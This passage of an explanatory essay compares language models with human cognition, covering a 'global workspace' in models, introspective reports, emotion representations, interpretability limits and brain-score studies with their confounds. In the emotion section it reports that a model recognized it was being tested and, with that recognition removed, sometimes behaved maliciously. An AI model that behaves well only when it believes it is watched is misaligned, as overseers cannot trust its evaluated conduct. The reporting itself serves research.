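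This is evidence of a likeness that the final output doesn't fully reveal, and nobody had trained the models to hesitate where people do. But it doesn't yet show that people and models share a process. Many of the individual correlations were close to zero. An external factor could also make the same question hard for both. Chicago comes up much more often than Springfield in conversation and in text, which could make two systems favour Chicago early on even if they resolve the conflict in completely different ways. Hu and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and they compare summaries of the whole process rather than matching particular layers to particular moments.

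In 2025, Kuribayashi and colleagues reported that predictions from a language model's earlier layers correspond better to fast measures of reading, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while predictions from later layers correspond better to slower signals, such as the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word appears. The order of the layers may therefore roughly match the order of events in a reader. This would not be surprising if both the model and the reader process a word's form before its meaning in context, even if they do so in different ways.

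### Silent reasoning

The clearest human-like division of labour found so far concerns what a model can report. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, specialized systems do most of the brain's work automatically, and we become conscious of information when it enters a *global workspace*, which many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models.

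The researchers began with one property of conscious thoughts, that a person can put them into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary (strictly, each token), they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find the patterns that generally make a word available to the model, even when the model doesn't use it. They call the collection of these patterns the *J-space*.

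The patterns do much more than prepare words. When the researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 became active. In another test, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model named the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that a model with the workspace blocked can still talk normally but can no longer do harder reasoning.

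This evidence is impressive because the researchers chose the patterns for one property and then found others that could easily have been absent. Mimicry doesn't explain it well, since training rewarded human-like text and useful answers but not having a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a workspace develops because it lets a model write an intermediate result once, in a common format that many later calculations can use. If they are right, brains and models are alike in this way because they face the same problem. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it invited outside comment, and Neel Nanda, who leads the equivalent team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

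The J-space resembles the human workspace mainly in broad outline. In the brain, signals circulating between regions keep the workspace active, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Dehaene and colleagues, who include two of the theory's main developers, expect human workspace neurons to have a special anatomy, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. People can hold about three or four items in working memory. The J-space holds about 25 concepts at once, but many overlap, and later analysis put the number of coherent ideas at about six. There are signs that the J-space settles on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, as the human workspace does, but the theory's developers want more direct tests.

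### Reports about internal states

The experiment with Spanish and French also bears on whether models can report on themselves. The passage was still in Spanish, so the false answer came from the altered pattern, not the text. The model's report therefore depended on its internal state, which is a minimum requirement for introspection. An October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, also found evidence that language models can introspect.

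But the process that chose the words kept working in Spanish, and the report did not describe it. Claude's account of how it added numbers failed in much the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude can report what is in the J-space when asked but is less able to report on the rest of its activity. Routine calculations normally take place outside the J-space, so we should expect a model's reports to be more accurate about intermediate ideas than about how it processed them.

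People have a similar limitation. Dehaene and colleagues mention visual illusions that change what people see and say but don't necessarily affect how they move their hands. So a model's mistakes about itself don't alone set it apart from us. It would be better to compare which kinds of process people and models are accurate about, and they seem to differ on column addition.

### Emotion concepts

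Models also have internal representations of emotions. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that found one for desperation. They also found, in safety tests of Anthropic's models, that "panic" could become active in the J-space when the written reply showed no sign of it. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared there. Dehaene and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues as finding that the intensity of emotion in Claude varies continuously.

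A model may represent panic only to track what someone else feels, just as it may represent anger to predict what an angry writer will say. Gurnee and colleagues found that later training changes whose point of view the J-space reflects. In a finished chatbot, reactions that suit the assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear while the model is still processing the user's message. This makes it more plausible that the state belongs to the character the model is playing rather than only describing someone else.

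In a person, panic does more than bring the word to mind. It makes the heart race, narrows attention, and can lead people to do things they later regret. The method used to find the J-space picks out patterns that make certain words more likely, so a pattern for "panic" affects the model's words by definition. To find out whether it has any of panic's other effects, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model makes different decisions.

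Such tests have worked for other states. During some safety tests, patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" indicated that the model had recognized that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. People who believe they are being watched often behave better too, so this state seems to have part of the causal role its name suggests. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the patterns for words such as "honest" undid most of the improvement.

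So some internal states with human names do influence what models do, and an emotion could pass the same kind of test. But it would have only some of the roles that the emotion has in humans. Dehaene and colleagues point out that the models lack a body and a lasting memory of past episodes, so an emotion can't raise their pulse, and they can't still feel dread the next day about a conversation that went badly.

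### How complete these accounts are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their second network doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly. It also reuses the model's attention patterns without explaining why the model attends where it does.

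Because of these gaps, evidence that a model has some human-like step is usually stronger than evidence that it lacks one. Intervention can show that Claude uses a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, even if most of the model remains unexplained. Showing that Claude never carries a 1 is much harder, because the unexplained part might include a carry.

Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the scientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that several common methods for explaining networks can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.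 Fitting the helix to numbers in random order is one control that guards against this.

Two leading teams have since scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure its progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into parts and describing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

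One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. As that ability grows, the text a model writes before answering becomes a less complete record of its reasoning, and comparing that text with human reasoning becomes less informative.

Cammarata takes a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata attributes to ordinary problems with the model's design and with the tools used to study it. After improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy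 to interpret. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

If this is right, finding the parts of a model will be much easier than many researchers feared and won't require a second network. Researchers will still have to work out what the parts do together. Nikankin and colleagues could name a rule for nine in ten of the neurons important for arithmetic, but the next team to study some of the same models gave a different account, in which the models add numbers with a clock-like algorithm.

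## Comparing models with brain recordings

Researchers can record a person's brain activity while the person reads or listens, though they can't swap that activity as they can in a language model. They can then give a model the same text and check how closely its internal activity corresponds to the recordings. Many studies have found a correspondence, as we would expect if hard tasks have few solutions, but researchers disagree about what produces it.

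### Predicting a brain from a model

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, and its blood supply takes several seconds to respond to their activity. Other studies use electrodes on the surface of the brain, which respond much faster but cover less of it.

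The standard method has four steps:

1. A person reads a few hundred sentences in the scanner, and researchers record how each voxel responds to each sentence.
2. The researchers give a language model the same sentences and record one layer's activity. For GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, this comes to 1,600 numbers per sentence.
3. Using most of the sentences, they find a weighted sum of these numbers that comes close to each voxel's response.
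4. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

The last step is essential because, with 1,600 weights and only a few hundred sentences, a weighted sum could fit the sentences in step 3 perfectly even if the model's numbers were random.

Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers estimate the best correlation any model could achieve, often from how well other people's recordings predict a given person's. They call this the noise ceiling and divide by it:

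brain score = correlation between predicted and measured responses ÷ noise ceiling

If the correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the score is 0.75.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied this method to 43 models and three sets of recordings. The recordings came from people reading short passages in a scanner, patients with electrodes reading single sentences, and people listening to stories. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in responses to sentences, and the study became famous for this result. GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on the passages and the single sentences, but only 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimized for prediction.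 Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, was more careful in *AI hints at how the brain processes language* (Axios, 2021), where she called the result very suggestive, but not direct evidence of how the brain processes language.

The ceiling for the passages was 0.32, so a perfect score for "explainable" variance meant a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in a voxel's responses. A high score shows that the model's activity contains information that varies with the voxel's response and that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show what the information is or how either system produced it.

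### Two signals that follow sentence position

Suppose people read many passages of four sentences each. In every passage, a certain voxel's response rises from 2 to 3, then 5, then 6, perhaps because readers pay more attention as they go on. A language model receives information about the position of each token, so one of its internal numbers might be 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same sentences. The correlation between the two is 0.99. The formula

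predicted response = 0.5 + 1.4 × position

gives 1.9, 3.3, 4.7 and 6.1, and it would work just as well on new passages about any subject. Yet the model's number would be the same if the passages were gibberish, and the voxel might have nothing to do with language. To expose the problem, we could compare only sentences that come third in their passages. The model's number is the same for all of them, so it can't predict any differences in the voxel's response.

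In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for problems like this in the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They began with the test sentences, which the earlier study had picked at random, so the sentences used for fitting often included others from the same passage. Because brain activity changes slowly, the response to one sentence carries a lot of information about the response to the next.

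To see how much this helped, they built a baseline that recorded only which sentences were close together in the same passage, and none of their words. It predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. On the stories, it predicted over 100 times as much of the variation as GPT-2 XL. When the researchers held out whole passages or stories instead, the baseline inevitably became useless. GPT-2 XL could still predict responses to the passages, but did no better than chance on the stories.

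They then tested how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success on the passages could be reproduced by simple features. One feature represented each word's meaning with a list of numbers that stayed the same in every sentence. Another distinguished senses of a word, such as the animal and computer senses of "mouse". The table gives the average share of the variation that each set of features predicted in two experiments. Each row adds a feature to the ones above it, though the researchers left out earlier features that didn't help.

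| Features | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 2.2% |
| + fixed word meanings | 3.2% |
| + word senses | 3.3% |
| + sentence structure | 3.5% |
| + GPT-2 XL | 3.8% |
| *GPT-2 XL alone* | *3.4%* |

Sentence length, position and fixed word meanings therefore did almost as well as GPT-2 XL, although none of them requires combining words into a sentence.

Length and position also explained why untrained models had scored surprisingly well. Each token in an untrained GPT-2 XL adds a small positive amount to some of the model's internal values. When researchers add up the activity for a whole sentence, longer sentences therefore get larger totals, even though the network has learned nothing. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested instead that the design of these models might already make them somewhat brain-like.

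Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that position, the number of words and fixed word meanings accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL predicted in each of the three sets of recordings. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction also disappeared when they held out whole passages and compared only models that take context into account.

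This seriously weakens the original argument that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction, but it doesn't rule out further similarities between brains and models. Position may be correlated with real language processing, since activity at many of the electrodes builds up during a sentence as the reader works out its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues also limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one chose its test data at random. Studies with longer stories and more data per person often find higher brain scores for models that predict better.

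### What survives the controls

Some experiments rule out sentence length and position as explanations for the match between model and brain. Tuckute, Fedorenko and their colleagues (2023) had people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, one at a time and in random order. A model that used GPT's internal activity could still predict how strongly the brain's language regions responded to each sentence. The researchers then used the model to choose new sentences meant to raise or lower the response. This is good evidence that something about the words themselves contributes to the match, but that could be their individual meanings alone rather than how a reader combines them.

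Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested the worry that any large network might fit brain recordings if it has enough numbers to choose from. The study used the passage recordings and 19 language models. The match remained after Parra compressed the brain data to 50 numbers per sentence, but vanished for models of a similar design trained on proteins instead of text. So a network's size and design are not enough to produce the match. The match also fell sharply when Parra removed information about word position from the models. Parra takes this to show that word order matters, but removing position may also make a sentence's length harder to recover from the model's activity.

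The most informative study, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), tested eight Pythia models at 34 points during their training on 300 billion tokens. Schrimpf helped lead the study, and its methods were stricter than those of the 2021 study. Holding out whole topics halved the raw correlations for the passages, but the models still predicted the recordings.

Scores stayed near those of an untrained model for about the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. The models' grasp of grammar followed a similar path, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long afterwards. Scores for a brain region that handles vision hardly changed. Sentence length and position are available to an untrained network, so they don't easily explain a rise that comes with learning grammar. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting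 brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a related pattern. As a model learned grammar, at around 10 billion tokens, it suddenly became better at predicting activity in the left side of the brain than in the right. In most people, the left side does more of the language processing.

It makes sense that models' brain scores don't track their reasoning ability, because these studies look only at the brain's language network. This set of regions responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, and people who lose their language after damage to it can often still do mathematics. A high score for the language network is therefore no evidence that a model reasons as people do. AlKhamissi and colleagues would like to test regions involved in reasoning, but the sentences used in existing recordings don't reliably engage them.

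*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to predict brain activity *badly* while still predicting text well. These models did worse on tests of grammar and meaning, and the researchers conclude that similarity to the brain is crucial for strong language ability. That conclusion seems too strong. If fixed word meanings help to predict brain activity, then training a model to predict it badly will probably damage the model's information about what words mean, which any system needs to handle language, however it works.

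Other researchers draw a more modest conclusion. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) infers "at least some correspondence" between the representations in models and in the language network, but not a one-to-one match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far each layer compressed its information explained which layers fitted best. The study concludes that the match is more robust, but less informative about shared mechanisms, than people thought. This seems right, given the success of fixed word meanings.

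### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A brain score can rank models, but it doesn't set a threshold for counting a model as brain-like. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose using the differences between people as the standard. To pass their test, a model must match human behaviour, and its internal activity must differ from a person's brain activity no more than one person's brain activity differs from another's.

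For the internal part, researchers choose a distance measure and apply it to every pair of brains, then to the model and each brain. Suppose the distances between three people's brains are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35. A model at 0.42, 0.39 and 0.43 from those brains would pass, and one at 0.65, 0.60 and 0.62 should fail. Feather and colleagues ask for a statistical test of whether the two sets of distances differ, and also require that the model's distances not be systematically larger. The second requirement is necessary because a small study can easily miss a difference. With three distances in each set, even the model that should fail would give *p* = 0.1 on a standard two-sided rank test, which researchers don't usually count as significant.

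Models of vision are already close to this standard in some cases. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals for part of the macaque visual system and for the mouse visual cortex. Models don't reach the standard for hearing, language or understanding physical events. No model passes the complete test, because a model's behaviour must match too, and superhuman performance counts against it.

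AlKhamissi and colleagues give a rough idea of where language models stand. They scored SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights, against ceilings that mostly come from how well other people's recordings predict a person's:

| Recordings | Score at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Short passages | 1.05 |
| Eight-word sentences (electrodes) | 0.82 |
| Six-word sentences | 0.63 |
| Stories, first set | 0.13 |
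| Stories, second set | 0.05 |

The best score is for the passages, where simple features can account for most of it. The ceiling there is also very uncertain. Schrimpf and colleagues put it at 0.32, while AlKhamissi and colleagues put it at 0.09 and 0.14 for the two passage experiments. A correlation of 0.12 would therefore score about 0.4 on the older estimate, but about 1.4 or 0.8 on the newer ones.

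Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a harder test for language models, with four criteria. A model had to predict brain activity better than a series of controls, reproduce patterns that brains share, lose the right predictions when Jia removed particular information, and approach the similarity between brains. None of the 146 combined results passed. The criteria can be met, since an artificial signal passed all four and one person's repeated recordings passed the comparison of patterns. But the standard is severe, because a model had to beat whichever control did best, and some controls were rearranged versions of its own activity, which might still carry real information about language. Jia doesn't present the result as a general verdict on language models.

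A model could pass this test and still work differently from a brain. For example, if two readers' brains both respond more strongly towards the end of a passage, their responses become more similar, and a model that tracks position can share that similarity. A tougher test is to compare relations between regions. If a model resembles one brain region, it should also resemble the other regions to the degree that this region does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* applied this test to vision and found that the patterns of similarity between regions were very stable from one person to another, but that even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. This is closer to a test of functional organization, which depends on how the parts are related as well as on what information each contains.

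### Recurrence, learning and data

Some differences between brains and transformers, such as recurrence, would remain even if every brain score were perfect. Because signals circulate in the brain, the brain can use the same neurons repeatedly on one problem, while a transformer uses each layer only once per token. Hadidi and colleagues also tested recurrent language models, which update an internal state with each word. These predicted brain activity about as well as transformers did, so the scores are not sensitive to this difference in design.

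Whether recurrence matters depends on how finely we describe a system's organization. A loop that runs ten times and a stack of ten layers can pass through the same ten states, like the program McDermott imagined unrolling. If we describe only the sequence of states, the two have the same organization. If we count components, as Chalmers does, they differ, because the loop reuses one component and the stack has ten. The difference can also affect behaviour, since a loop can run an eleventh time on a hard problem, while a stack needs another layer or has to write out an intermediate step.

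People also learn while they use language, whereas a model's weights usually stay fixed. This makes little difference over a short conversation, since a person and a chatbot can both use your name ten minutes after you tell them. But next week the person may still remember it, and the chatbot won't unless its software has saved a note. Over that longer period, the two differ even at a coarse grain. Most brain recordings can't reveal this difference because they last a few hours at most and, as *Linguistics and human brain* points out, usually involve people who are just reading or listening.

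Language models also learn from far more text than any person encounters. By one common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words in ten years, while the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, around 3,000 times as many. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues reported that a model trained on a realistic amount of text for a child could predict brain activity well. But Hadidi and colleagues note that the test sentences in this study were also chosen at random, and that Hadidi's wordless baseline does comparably well under those conditions.

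People also learn about the world by seeing and touching things and by dealing with other people. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses that language models predicted worst mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on text about these subjects improved GPT-2 XL's predictions, so at least part of the mismatch with brain responses came from the model's training rather than its lack of a body.

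The amount of data a system learned from is part of its history, so it doesn't directly determine how the finished system is organized. Two systems that add numbers can both work column by column even if one needed a thousand times as many examples to learn how. But a learner that needs that many more examples probably learns by a different procedure or starts with different biases, and either could lead it to do the task differently.
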